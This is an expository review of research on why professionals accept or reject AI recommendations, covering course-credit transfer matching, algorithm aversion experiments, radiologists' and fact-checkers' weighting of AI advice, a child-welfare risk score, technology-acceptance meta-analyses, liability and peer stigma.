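It is less clear how many credits students lose because colleges fail to recognise matching courses. A US government report put the average loss at 43% of a transferring student's credits, but Government Technology notes that the data cover 2004 to 2009. AACRAO describes newer research at CUNY in which only 2.7% of credits stopped counting towards a degree because of transfer. This measure is much narrower because it excludes credits that would not have counted towards the degree anyway. The State University of New York (SUNY), where Kwak and colleagues did their work, accepts 64 to 67% of transfer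 students' credits and aims for 80%.

Few colleges use AI to process transfer credit. For *AI-Supported Credit Mobility*, Kilgore and Boeding (2025) surveyed 119 credit transfer professionals, each from a different institution. Of the 114 who answered the question about AI use, only 17 (15%) said their institution used it for any part of the process. Most of those institutions used it to read transcripts, build articulation rules or prepare files for human review, and only a few used it to judge whether courses were equivalent. The response rate was 6%, so these figures are a rough guide at best. About 120 campuses are now piloting a tool from Pardos's laboratory.

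### How the model chose its suggestions

For both surveys, Kwak and colleagues used SBERT, a language model that turns a short text into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors. The researchers gave SBERT the title and catalogue description of every course. They then compared the vector for the student's original course with the vector for each course at the receiving college, using a measure called cosine similarity:

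$$\text{cosine similarity} = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The top of the fraction is found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Dividing by the lengths of the two vectors means that only their directions matter. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, so their similarity is (12 + 12)/25, or 0.96. The similarity of (3, 4) and (4, −3) is 0 because they are at right angles. The calculation is the same for SBERT's vectors, which contain hundreds of numbers. The seven courses with the highest similarity became the suggestions.

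This method always produces seven suggestions, even when the receiving college teaches nothing equivalent. It also uses only catalogue information, not syllabuses, assignments or past articulation decisions.

Catalogue descriptions can leave out the information a reviewer most needs. Pardos gives the example of two courses with similar titles, Data Structures at the University of California, Berkeley, and Data Structures and Algorithms at Laney College, a community college in California. Berkeley's description lists queues, trees, hash tables, sorting, searching and an introduction to the programming language Java. Laney's is a single sentence about using abstract forms of data in programming, so a reviewer could not tell from it whether students there learn any Java.

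SBERT was only moderately accurate when Kwak and colleagues tested it on course matches that SUNY had already approved. It suggested the approved course first in 41% of cases and included it in its top five suggestions in 71%.

### The two surveys

The first survey involved 41 articulation staff from the New York State Transfer and Articulation Association. The researchers drew five sets of ten Laney courses at random, with 45 different courses in all, and gave each participant one set. For each Laney course, participants saw seven Berkeley courses and either picked the one that matched or answered that none did. They picked a course in 63.25% of scenarios. (That is exactly 253 out of 400, although 41 people with ten scenarios each would give 410 answers, so some answers are probably missing.)

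These participants worked in New York but judged courses at two California colleges, which they probably did not know well. The second survey was closer to real work because the suggestions came from the participants' own institutions. Nineteen SUNY faculty each judged eight scenarios, and they picked a course in 90 of the 152 scenarios (59.21%).

The four-percentage-point gap between staff and faculty could easily be due to chance. If every answer were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would run from 59% to 68% for staff and from 51% to 67% for faculty. The real uncertainty is greater because answers from the same person tend to be similar.

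The faculty picked 90 of the 1,064 courses suggested to them, about 8%. A SUNY course usually has only one counterpart at another SUNY college, so at least six of the seven suggestions will normally be wrong, and the low rate is not a sign of hostility. If the tool had offered only its top suggestion, the acceptance rate would probably have been between 8% and 59%.

Kwak and colleagues think these rates are higher than practitioners would expect, especially for faculty. They suggest people welcome AI in laborious work because it saves effort and does not threaten their expertise. This is plausible, but they report no comparison between people with heavy and light workloads that would test it.

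The staff survey comes from a 2023 conference paper by Xu, Pardos and Pai, *Convincing the Expert: Reducing Algorithm Aversion in Administrative Higher Education Decision-making*. Kwak and colleagues cite it for the workload figure and for the point that experts often reject an AI's recommendations after seeing errors, because they expect a lot from AI. They do not describe any intervention to reduce aversion, and they give one acceptance rate, 63.25%, for all the staff. If Xu and colleagues presented the tool differently to different participants, that rate is an average and does not show how the presentation affected acceptance.

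### What the participants objected to

The most common complaint in participants' optional comments was that the model matched words rather than content. One staff member pointed out that it had paired Topics in Algebra with Elements of Algebra, probably because both titles contain "algebra". Another objected to a match between Asian-American Communities and South Asian American Historical and Contemporary Issues. Both descriptions mention social, political and economic matters, but the second course covers a much narrower group of people.

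The second objection is stronger because the catalogue descriptions are enough to show that the two Asian-American studies courses differ in scope. The first objection was only that the algebra courses "could be entirely different", and a reviewer would need the syllabuses to tell whether they are.

The complaint is a fair description of the problem, even though SBERT does more than count shared words. SBERT gives courses on overlapping subjects similar vectors, but it doesn't identify which differences should rule out a match. Cosine similarity is also the same in both directions, so it can't show when articulation should go only one way. A course that covers everything in a narrower one might reasonably count as the narrower course, while the narrower course might not count as the broader one.

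One faculty member objected that academic language is full of jargon, and that the same term can mean different things on different campuses. For example, one campus uses "concurrent enrollment" for what some others call "dual enrollment", although the two terms can also refer to different programmes. The faculty member therefore would not trust the AI's percentage of confidence in its suggestions, or trust a less experienced colleague to make a sound decision based on it.

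That distrust is reasonable unless someone has checked the percentages against results. A cosine similarity of 0.9 does not mean a match has a 90% chance of being right. To justify a confidence score of 90%, a developer would have to show that faculty approve about nine in ten of the suggestions with that score.

Kilgore and Boeding's respondents had similar worries. They feared that AI would miss nuances in course content and struggle to judge learning outcomes from titles and descriptions. They also wanted human oversight, and some expected faculty to worry about losing control over credit decisions. Most had probably never used such a tool, since 85% of their institutions did not use AI for credit transfer, and 57% of respondents knew nothing about how generative AI could be applied to it. Still, 45% thought that AI could improve the process, and another 49% thought it possible.

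Before they saw any of the model's suggestions, some participants in Kwak and colleagues' surveys may therefore have expected it to match words. That expectation could still be accurate, because people who compare courses for a living know how misleading a catalogue can be. But their comments would then reflect the expectation as well as the model's mistakes.

### Three ways to reach 60%

An acceptance rate of about 60% might seem to show that professionals are fairly open to AI, or that they are still reluctant to use it. It could also have little to do with their attitudes. In this hypothetical example, three groups of reviewers all accept a suggestion in 60% of scenarios:

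| Reviewers | Right match is on the list | They accept it | When it is not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 60% of scenarios | Always | They reject every course |
| Distrustful | 90% of scenarios | Two thirds of the time | They reject every course |
| Careless | 40% of scenarios | Always | They accept a wrong course a third of the time |

Accurate reviewers accept a mediocre tool's correct suggestions and reject its wrong ones. Distrustful reviewers reject correct suggestions even from a good tool, and careless reviewers approve credit for courses that don't match. Kwak and colleagues do not report how often the right course was on the list or whether participants picked it, so we can't tell from the surveys which group the participants most resemble.

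The test of SBERT does little to show whether faculty rejected correct suggestions. It covered courses with an approved match, and the match was among the first five suggestions 71% of the time. If every course in the faculty survey had a counterpart and SBERT did equally well, the right course would have been on the list in at least 71% of scenarios. Faculty accepted a course in only 59%, so they would have rejected some correct suggestions. But if only four in five of the courses had a counterpart, the right course would have been among the first five in about 57% of scenarios, and an accurate reviewer would have accepted a course about as often as the faculty did.

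The staff survey is even harder to interpret, because the SUNY test didn't directly measure matches between Laney and Berkeley. Community colleges often teach vocational subjects that a research university doesn't offer. If the random draw included many such courses, a rate of 63% would look high, and some of the accepted matches were probably wrong.

Neither survey included a group who received the same suggestions from a person. If participants would have rejected just as many of a colleague's suggestions, their rejections don't show algorithm aversion. They might also have been judging the other college rather than the AI. Logue and colleagues asked faculty whether transfer students should sometimes retake courses in their major even after doing well in them. Agreement averaged 4.3 out of 7 among faculty at CUNY's most selective colleges and 3.4 among community college faculty. A professor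 who strongly agrees that students should sometimes retake these courses would probably refuse many matches no matter who proposed them.

Researchers could separate these explanations by showing every participant the same seven courses but telling half of them that a transfer officer had chosen the list. They would include only courses for which faculty had already decided whether a match existed, to count correct and incorrect rejections separately. A difference between the two groups would be evidence about perceptions of AI, and errors common to both would reflect the difficulty of the task.

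Kwak and colleagues acknowledge that people might examine suggestions more closely when students' credits are at stake than in these hypothetical scenarios. They do not know whether closer examination would lower acceptance more than a better model would raise it. But reviewers making a real decision would also receive documents on the course's content, which could either confirm or rule out a doubtful match such as the algebra pair.

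## Why do experts reject suggestions that are right?

The SUNY faculty rejected all seven suggested courses in about two fifths of scenarios, but the survey can't show how many of those rejections were mistakes. Other studies, using tasks with known answers, have found that people often reject correct advice. Some lose confidence in a tool after seeing it make a mistake. Others give too much weight to their own judgment, or too little to the tool's advice. But a professional may also have information that the tool lacks, so rejecting its advice can be sensible even if the advice turns out to be right.

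### Losing confidence after a mistake

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments on whether people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In the first, 361 people in a university laboratory acted as business school admissions officers. They read the applications of real past students, with details such as test scores and work experience, and forecast how each student had ranked among classmates. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same details.

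The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw the true results. The second saw the model's forecasts for 15 students and the true results, the third saw both sets of forecasts, and the fourth skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's for the next ten students. Each forecast within five percentiles of the truth earned $1.

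The model was more accurate, as its forecasts missed by 22 percentiles on average and the participants' missed by 27. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't. The result was the same in two studies where 410 and 1,036 online workers ranked American states by number of airline passengers, even though the workers' errors were almost twice as large as the model's. It was also the same in a study where 354 people chose between the model's forecasts and another person's, so attachment to one's own work can't be the whole explanation.

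Across the five studies, 741 people saw forecasts from both the model and a human, and the model did better for 610 of them. Even those people were less likely to choose the model than people who had not seen it perform, although the difference was not statistically significant in one of the four studies that allowed this comparison.

In the first study, people who had seen only the model's forecasts rated their confidence in it at 2.49 out of 5, compared with 3.04 in the group that skipped the practice. Seeing their own mistakes had a smaller, non-significant effect on people's confidence in themselves (2.47 against 2.70).

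Some loss of confidence was justified. In the largest study, people with no experience of the task expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it could rank only 6 correctly. People who had seen it perform expected 15. Practice also lowered people's expectations of themselves from 17 states to 8, when the true figure was about 2. On this measure, people learned from both human mistakes and the model's.

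People's choices are stronger evidence of bias. Those who had seen the model perform were, on average, about as confident in it as in the human forecaster, but most still bet on the human. In the largest study, even among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 55% of those who had seen it perform bet on it, compared with 63% of those who had not.

These participants were online workers and laboratory volunteers in their early twenties, and their task differed from professional work. They made one choice that covered all the paid forecasts, whereas a doctor can accept a tool's advice for one patient and reject it for the next. They also learned the true result straight after each practice forecast, but a radiologist may never find out whether a suggestion was right. She will therefore mostly notice mistakes she can recognise on sight, as the college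 staff did when the AI paired two algebra courses.

The evidence from professionals gives the theory little support so far. The business practitioners in Kotzian and colleagues' experiment had seen the forecasters' past errors but did not clearly penalise the AI for them. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, 2020) cites a 2003 survey of 240 firms, many of which did not use algorithms for forecasting even though the firms that did made fewer errors. The survey shows that businesses neglect useful tools, but not that they do so because of the algorithms' earlier mistakes.

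### Giving one's own judgment too much weight

People can also reject a tool without thinking any less of it. In one study, Dietvorst and colleagues paid some participants for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, a much easier target than five percentiles. Fewer of these participants chose the model. They were about as confident in the model as other participants were (2.84 out of 5 against 2.73), but more confident in themselves (3.20 against 2.67).

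*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) measured how 227 professional radiologists combined their own judgment with an AI's. The radiologists estimated the probability that past patients had various chest conditions. They always saw the X-ray, and in some cases they also saw the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI used only the X-ray. Few chest conditions have a definitive test, so the researchers took the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer.

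The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they could see its predictions, their estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's, but on average they became no more accurate. Only 16% of those surveyed afterwards thought the tool was inaccurate and 13% thought it was unlikely to help in practice, so hostility to it does not explain the lack of improvement.

To find out what went wrong, the researchers used data from 68 radiologists who had read the same X-rays with and without the AI. They fitted a version of Bayes' rule in which people can give each source of evidence the wrong weight:

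$$\log(\text{final odds}) = b \times \log(\text{AI's likelihood ratio}) + d \times \log(\text{odds from own reading})$$

Someone who weighs the AI and their own reading correctly gives each a weight of 1. The radiologists gave the AI a weight of 0.26 and their own reading a weight of 0.87.

Suppose that half of all patients have a condition. A radiologist reads a patient's X-ray and estimates a 20% chance of it, while the AI's independent prediction is 80%. The two pieces of evidence are equally strong and point in opposite directions, so her final estimate should be 50%. With the weights above, her estimate is only 30%. The radiologists' decisions implied that they considered a missed condition about twice as bad as a false alarm, which makes a follow-up worthwhile when the probability is above 33%. She therefore rejects the AI's warning, although she would have ordered a follow-up if she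 had weighed the evidence correctly.

The radiologists' second mistake, which the Danish physicians also made, was to treat the AI's prediction as independent of what they already knew. The radiologists and the AI had looked at the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist notices a shadow and estimates a 60% chance of disease, and the AI predicts 30%. If only 10% of patients have the disease, 30% looks like further evidence for it, so she raises her estimate. But she has already taken the shadow into account, and the AI's weaker response to it may be a reason to lower her estimate.

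This second mistake explains why the AI's help could do harm. A radiologist who only gives the AI too little weight still moves her estimate in the right direction, so she does at least as well as she would without it. One who ignores the overlap can move in the wrong direction or go too far. Agarwal and colleagues used their model to sort the readings by which of these it predicted, then compared the results with the radiologists' actual errors, on a scale from 0 to 1:

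| Predicted response to the AI | Share of readings | Change in average error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25% | −0.111 |
| Right direction, possibly too far | 54% | +0.033 |
| Wrong direction | 22% | +0.043 |

The gains and losses almost exactly cancel out. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would correct only the first mistake.

The radiologists gave their own readings slightly less than full weight, so they were not overconfident in them. Overconfidence was the main problem in a later experiment, reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026). The participants were members of the American public recruited online, not professional fact-checkers. In the first stage, 1,501 people judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web, and they saw OpenAI's GPT-4o's estimate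 of the probability that each statement was true. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities to match the facts, so about 70% of the statements marked "70%" were true, and they explained this to the participants.

The participants classified 73.5% of statements correctly, and they would have scored 73.3% by always following the AI. Whether their own judgment helped depended on how certain the AI was. When it was completely uncertain, they were right 62% of the time, so they added useful information. But when its probability was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow it, so they were rejecting advice in the cases where it was most likely to be right.

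The researchers fitted the same kind of formula to these answers. The table applies both sets of weights to the example of a person whose own evidence suggests 20% and an AI whose prediction is 80%. (It leaves out any constant in the fitted formulas.)

| | Weight on AI | Weight on own evidence | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Radiologists | 0.26 | 0.87 | 30% |
| Online fact-checkers | 0.8 | 1.6 | 25% |

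Both groups end up well below 50%, the radiologists mainly because they discount the AI and the fact-checkers mainly because they overrate their own evidence. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimated that correcting the fact-checkers' overconfidence would raise their accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their underuse of the AI would add only 0.1 points. The fact-checkers' overconfidence was also plain from their answers, since 29% of the statements they rated as certainly false were true. It was worst among those who had not looked anything up.

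The researchers suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it. This is only a hypothesis, because the two experiments also differed in their tasks, AI tools and methods of estimating the weights. Neither team registered this part of its analysis in advance.

Feedback may also have helped the fact-checkers learn how good the AI was, because they saw its probability beside the true answer after every statement. In the business school experiment, seeing mistakes reduced people's confidence. The fact-checkers saw the AI's mistakes too, yet they gave it nearly as much weight as it deserved. A probability of 70% is never plainly wrong, so mistakes in this form may reduce confidence less than a forecast that misses by 22 percentiles.

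### Five beliefs about AI

People may also distrust AI for reasons unrelated to its track record or their own ability. *Psychological factors underlying attitudes toward AI tools* (De Freitas et al., 2023) reviews research on resistance to AI and groups the sources of that resistance into five barriers. The table lists these barriers alongside the evidence from the professionals described so far.

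| Barrier | What people believe | Evidence from professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity | Nobody can see how AI reaches its answers | Danish physicians who complained of this used the tool less |
| Emotionlessness | AI can't do work that requires feeling | No direct test |
| Rigidity | AI can't learn or adapt to individual cases | Credit transfer staff feared that AI would miss nuances |
| Autonomy | AI takes control away from people | Some credit transfer staff expected faculty to fear this |
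| Group membership | AI is not human, and so is less worthy of trust | Label experiments, with mixed results |

Only the last row contains causal evidence, because only the label experiments randomly assigned professionals to advice from AI or from people. These experiments don't isolate the effect of group membership, since the label "AI" may also make advice seem opaque, unfeeling or rigid. But they are evidence against a general dislike of anything that isn't human, since Kennedy and colleagues' respondents slightly favoured an algorithm over a judge for predicting crime.

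The evidence for separate barriers comes largely from consumers and the general public. Many of the studies that De Freitas and colleagues cite appeared in marketing and consumer research journals. *Overcoming our psychological barriers to embracing AI* (Haslam, 2023), a summary by one of the review's co-authors, uses examples such as dating advice and music recommendations. Calling a tool "machine learning" rather than an "algorithm" can increase its use, which suggests that people care whether it can learn. A supposed weakness of AI can also attract people. Those seeking medication for a sexually transmitted disease prefer to deal with AI because they expect it to be less judgmental.

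These findings may not carry over to professionals. A patient who finds AI cold or inflexible worries about how it will treat her, whereas a doctor has to decide whether its advice is right for someone else. Rigidity seems the most likely of the five to matter to both. The lay participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments thought that people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, in which personalisation and the AI's perceived capability accounted for much of people's preference between AI and humans.

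The five barriers also leave out the fear of being replaced, a motive that professionals have and consumers usually don't. In the meta-analysis, people were more favourable to AI in countries with lower unemployment, and its co-author Lu suggests that people who worry about losing their jobs to AI are less likely to welcome it. Similarly, Dietvorst and colleagues found that participants were more willing to bet on the model when it competed with someone else's forecasts than with their own.

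### When the professional knows more than the tool

Rejecting a right suggestion can be a reasonable decision. In a hypothetical example, a tool that reads X-rays is right in 85% of cases overall, but in only 30% of patients who have had lung surgery, because it doesn't have their medical records. A doctor who knows about the surgery rejects the tool's yes/no suggestion for 100 of these patients. She is right for 70 of them and wrong for 30. Under the usual measures, those 30 rejections count as under-reliance. But if she can't tell which 30 suggestions are right, rejecting all 100 gives her the most correct answers.

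Radiologists do have information of this kind. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. Among patients with similar AI predictions, radiologists who had not seen those predictions also gave higher probabilities to the patients who had the condition. The AI alone scored 0.85 on a measure of how often a patient with the condition receives a higher probability than one without it. The researchers estimated that an ideal combination of the AI's predictions and the radiologists' would score 0.88. The radiologists' information was therefore useful, but not enough to justify ignoring the AI.

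De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied this problem in real decisions by child welfare hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that gives each report a risk score from 1 to 20, based on predictions of whether the child will be removed from home or referred again. If the predicted risk of removal is high enough, the tool labels the report a "mandatory screen-in". Staff can still decline to investigate with a supervisor's approval.

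A software fault then caused the tool to read some inputs as zero and display the wrong score for some families. This let the researchers study errors that no ethics board would have allowed them to introduce. They later recalculated the scores and checked whether staff had followed the faulty ones.

Staff investigated 66% of all reports labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those that should not have had the label. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30% of the others.

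The corrected score is only a prediction, however, so a worker who agrees with it could still be wrong. The researchers also checked what happened after the investigations. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15 but should have been higher, more than half of the investigations led the county to open a case and provide services, compared with 15% of the other investigations. The staff seem to have been right to investigate the cases whose scores were too low, even though the scores they saw were not alarming.

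This check works only for reports that staff investigated. If a worker overrides a high score and declines to investigate, there is no result to show whether she was right. Economists call this the selective labels problem. It affects most fields in which professionals can reject a tool's warning, because the rejection often prevents the test that would have shown whether the warning was correct.

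The only evidence on unnecessary warnings is therefore the corrected score, which suggests that staff have modest skill at spotting them. Staff overrode 43% of the mistaken labels but also 34% of all labels. If a quarter of the labels were mistaken, for example, staff overrode about 31% of the correct ones. Some overrides of correct labels may also have been justified, because the score measures risk to the child, while the decision to investigate also depends on what the caller said, whether the county has recently investigated the family and how many staff are available.

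De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff could catch errors because they still had the caller's account and direct access to the county's records, which contained the correct information. Staff had also learned to do the job before the tool existed, and the researchers don't know whether later recruits would do as well. Staff kept using the tool despite the faulty scores, and from its introduction until the data end in December 2017, they investigated more of the high-risk reports than before. However, they may not have known about the fault, and the need for a supervisor's approval gave them a reason to comply.

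Another method can detect unjustified rejections without judging each one separately. If people reject advice because they have better information and use it well, a formula that uses only their final estimate and the AI's prediction should not be more accurate than they are. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky built such a formula for their fact-checkers. It classified 75.3% of statements correctly, compared with 73.3% for the participants, who had seen the same predictions. At least 7.7% of the participants' errors therefore came from combining the evidence badly, and private information cannot explain them. The true share could be higher, because participants may also have known useful things that they did not reflect in their estimates.

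Private information is also worth less when the tool improves. The same researchers estimate that people would do better than GPT-4o on 45.5% of the statements, and that leaving those statements to people would make overall accuracy 2.3 percentage points higher than the AI's alone. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026 that could search the web, the share falls to 13.9% and the gain to 0.4 points. These figures are predictions based on how people responded to the older model. They also concern facts that anyone can look up, whereas a better model would still not have what a caller told the hotline unless someone supplied it.

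## How do workload, liability and colleagues' opinions affect use?

A professional can think a tool's suggestions are right and still not use it. She may not have time to open it. She may expect more blame for a mistake if the tool suggested it, or fear that colleagues will think less of her for using it. These reasons come from the job rather than any single suggestion, and they make up much of perceived fit. Most of the evidence comes from questionnaires and interviews, which show what professionals believe more clearly than what makes them act.

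### Predicting who will use a tool

The best-known explanation of why people use software at work is the technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis published in 1989. In this model, people intend to use a system if they believe it will improve their performance (perceived usefulness) and take little effort (perceived ease of use). Intention then leads to use. Measured accuracy isn't part of the model, so it can affect use only by changing what people believe.

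In 2003 Viswanath Venkatesh and colleagues merged this model with seven others into the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology, or UTAUT. UTAUT keeps usefulness and ease of use but renames them performance expectancy and effort expectancy, and it adds two more causes. Social influence is the belief that colleagues or managers think one should use the system. Facilitating conditions are the training, equipment and technical support that make use possible. These conditions can affect use directly, because a doctor who wants to use a tool still can't if the computers on her ward can't run it.

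Both models include little about the task itself. Task-technology fit, which Dale Goodhue and Ronald Thompson introduced in 1995, is how well a tool's functions match the demands of a task. For example, a list of seven possible course matches may suit a registrar building a database of equivalent courses, but not an adviser whose student needs an answer in ten minutes.

Dingel, Kleine and colleagues (2024), in *Predictors of Health Care Practitioners' Intention to Use AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, pooled 17 studies of 3,871 health practitioners and medical students. They calculated how strongly various beliefs correlate with the intention to use AI tools that recommend diagnoses or treatments:

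| Belief | Correlation with intention |
|---|---|
| Trust in the tool | 0.73 |
| Performance expectancy | 0.66 |
| Social influence | 0.66 |
| Facilitating conditions | 0.66 |
| Effort expectancy | 0.55 |
| Perceived risk | −0.21 |

Performance expectancy on its own accounts for 44% of the variation in intention, a share found by squaring the correlation between the two. The individual shares for the four UTAUT beliefs add up to more than 160%, but together the beliefs account for only 50% of the variation, so they must overlap a great deal. A doctor who expects a tool to help her also tends to find it easy to use and to think her colleagues approve of it.

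These correlations are high partly because Dingel and colleagues corrected them for imprecise questionnaires. The correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two scales' reliabilities. For example, the uncorrected correlation for performance expectancy is 0.59, which would become 0.66 if both scales had a reliability of 0.9.

A more serious problem is that respondents usually rate their beliefs and intentions in the same questionnaire. Someone who is enthusiastic about AI will give high ratings throughout, whether or not one belief causes another. The questions can also overlap in meaning. One item used to measure trust was the belief that AI could provide "completely accurate" help with diagnosis, which is close to saying that the tool is useful.

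The link between perceived usefulness and intention to use is also much weaker in some professions. *Faculty Acceptance of Generative AI in Higher Education* (Alotaibi, 2026) pooled ten surveys of university teachers and found a correlation of 0.26, which accounts for about 7% of the variation in intention.

### From intention to use

Critics often object that these models mostly predict what people say they will do. Only three of the 18 samples in Dingel and colleagues' analysis (478 people in total across the three) measured actual use. In those three, intention and use were closely related, with a corrected correlation of 0.85.

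*Determinants of Health Care Technology Adoption* (Thanthrige, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a larger analysis, suggests a much weaker link between intention and use. It combined 50 studies of health technology in general, including some studies of patients. The coefficient for the effect of intention on use was 0.20, meaning that people whose intention was one standard deviation stronger used the technology only a fifth of a standard deviation more. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier one, because it comes from models that can include other causes of use, such as facilitating conditions. But three small samples are a weak basis for assuming that doctors who say they will use an AI tool will do so.

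The same analysis gives some support to the idea of fit, since task-technology fit predicted intention almost as well as performance expectancy did (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.30). Results varied widely between studies, though, so neither average is much of a guide to a particular hospital.

Working conditions are one reason why professionals who intend to use AI might not do so. In *Attitudes, perceptions, and factors influencing the adoption of artificial intelligence*, a survey of health professionals in Saudi Arabia, 72% were willing to adopt AI in their practice, but only 37% thought their organisation provided adequate resources and support for it.

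### Why lawyers searched documents with AI and doctors did not

Interviews can show which features of a job matter, although not how much. The 16 people whom Yu and colleagues interviewed in the United States comprised six from medicine, four from journalism, four from the public sector and two from law. Some were researchers who had worked closely with practitioners. From their answers, Yu and colleagues derived four factors that influence whether a professional adopts a tool:

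- her background, including her experience and personal preferences
- her perceptions of the AI, such as its flaws and how far she can see its reasoning
- the consequences for her, including liability and workload
- the implications she expects for others, such as her employer, patients or clients

Several participants said that tools fitted badly into their workflow. One from medicine added that any extra effort can be too much where burnout is common. Suppose a tool takes one minute to open and read, and saves a doctor four minutes in one case out of five. Over 20 patients, she spends 20 minutes on the tool and saves 16, so she could have good reason to stop opening it even if she valued the four suggestions that saved her time.

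Yu and colleagues used the four factors to explain why professions differ in their use of AI to find and analyse documents. Nine participants from journalism, law and the public sector described this use, which lawyers call e-discovery. Such tools could also save doctors time reading patients' histories, but participants from medicine said that doctors seldom used them.

| Profession | Reasons to use AI for document search | Reasons not to |
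|---|---|---|
| Journalism | Reporters often work outside their expertise, and publishers want more output | Few, since a research mistake may bring only a mild reprimand |
| Law | Faster searches cut clients' bills and let firms take on more work | Lawyers may miss evidence or breach confidentiality |
| Public sector | Staff can easily spot some errors, such as a spreadsheet formula that fails | Agencies have little capacity to run complex models |
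| Medicine | Doctors could spend less time reading histories | Doctors doubt the benefit, fear malpractice claims and already have validated tools |

Liability alone can't explain doctors' reluctance, because lawyers also face serious consequences for mistakes and they use these tools. The main difference seems to be that lawyers are surer of the benefit. In discovery, a long-established stage of a lawsuit, lawyers have to sift through large numbers of documents, so the time saved is obvious and the client pays less. Doctors were less convinced that AI would add anything to the resources they already had.

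This comparison is only suggestive, because it rests on two people from law and on two from medicine who said that doctors seldom used the tools. Yu and colleagues also used the four factors to explain the same interviews they drew them from. They don't say how much each factor matters, so the factors could account for almost any pattern of adoption. They leave it to later research to test whether the factors predict anything.

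The interviews suggest that a profession's attitude to AI depends on the task rather than on a general dislike of AI. Participants from medicine spoke well of tools that rewrite medical text at a patient's reading level. Neither of the two participants from law mentioned using AI to adapt their writing to an audience, perhaps because clients pay them for their skill in persuasive communication. A questionnaire that gave each profession one score for its attitude to AI would miss these differences between tasks.

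### Liability and blame

Participants in the interviews worried about lawsuits, professional licences and credibility. Some vendors promise to compensate law firms for a chatbot's errors, but only the lawyer is responsible to the client. One participant from medicine would not want an algorithm to dictate doctors' decisions unless liability for those decisions also moved from the doctors to the algorithm. Another person noted that a judge who relied on a tool and got a decision wrong could lose votes at the next election.

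Participants also found mistakes by AI harder to defend than mistakes by people. One said that a person's mistake can be explained, for example by a lack of due diligence. Another pointed out that a defence lawyer can cross-examine a probation officer who predicts that a defendant will reoffend, but not a risk score.

Fear of the consequences seems to have a smaller effect in surveys than in the interviews. In Dingel and colleagues' analysis, perceived risk accounted for only about 4% of the variation in intention to use AI. The measure covered several kinds of risk, including data security, so it may understate the effect of legal liability. The result may also depend on the setting, since 11 of the 17 studies came from Asia and only one from the United States.

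People could also be more willing to use a tool if they can blame it for an unpopular decision. Maasland and Weißmüller tested this in *Blame the Machine?* (2022) with 288 young professionals and graduate students in Germany. They asked some participants whether they would delegate promotion decisions to an algorithm, and others whether they would delegate dismissals. If people use algorithms to avoid blame, they should delegate dismissals more readily than promotions.

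Participants tended to delegate dismissals more, but this depended heavily on whether they could test the algorithm first and on how much they trusted algorithmic and human forecasts. Overall, Maasland and Weißmüller found that aversion to the algorithm outweighed the wish to avoid blame. *Hiding Behind Machines* reviews earlier experiments that agree with this finding, in which people hesitated to let machines make decisions that affected someone else.

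People in these experiments handed over the whole decision, whereas a professional using a recommendation tool still makes it herself, so she has less chance of shifting the blame. She might even be blamed more if she rejects a warning that turns out to be right, especially if the software has kept a record. Yu and colleagues' interviews offer little evidence on this pressure to follow warnings, because the participants talked mostly about the danger of following bad advice.

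### What colleagues and patients think

One lawyer-researcher told Yu and colleagues that it had become "a little shameful" to use ChatGPT for legal work. Yang, Dai and colleagues measured this kind of stigma in an experiment with 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins, a large American hospital system (*Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, 2025). Each clinician read about a physician who recommended a new drug to a patient with diabetes. The researchers randomly varied whether the physician used no generative AI, used it to check a decision, or used it as the main aid in making one.

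| Physician's use of generative AI | Clinical skill (out of 7) | Competence (out of 7) | Patient's care experience (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.93 | 5.99 | 4.48 |
| To check a decision | 4.99 | 4.94 | 3.72 |
| As the main aid | 3.79 | 3.71 | 3.08 |

Clinicians rated a physician's clinical skill more than two points lower out of seven when the physician used AI as the main aid, and about one point lower when the physician used it only as a check. Yet the same clinicians rated generative AI as slightly useful for making accurate assessments (4.30 out of 7), and a version customised for their own institution as more useful (4.96). A hospital that asked its staff only whether AI was useful would therefore miss their lower opinion of people who use it.

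The experiment doesn't show that the stigma is specific to AI, because it did not include a physician who consulted a colleague or looked up a guideline. Yang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who asked for advice seemed less competent even when the advice improved their decisions, so the clinicians in their study may have rated the physician lower for needing help. Roughly 7% of the about 4,000 clinicians invited completed the survey, in August and September 2024, when fewer doctors had experience of such tools. The researchers did not test whether lower ratings lead to fewer referrals, or whether physicians avoid AI because they expect lower ratings.

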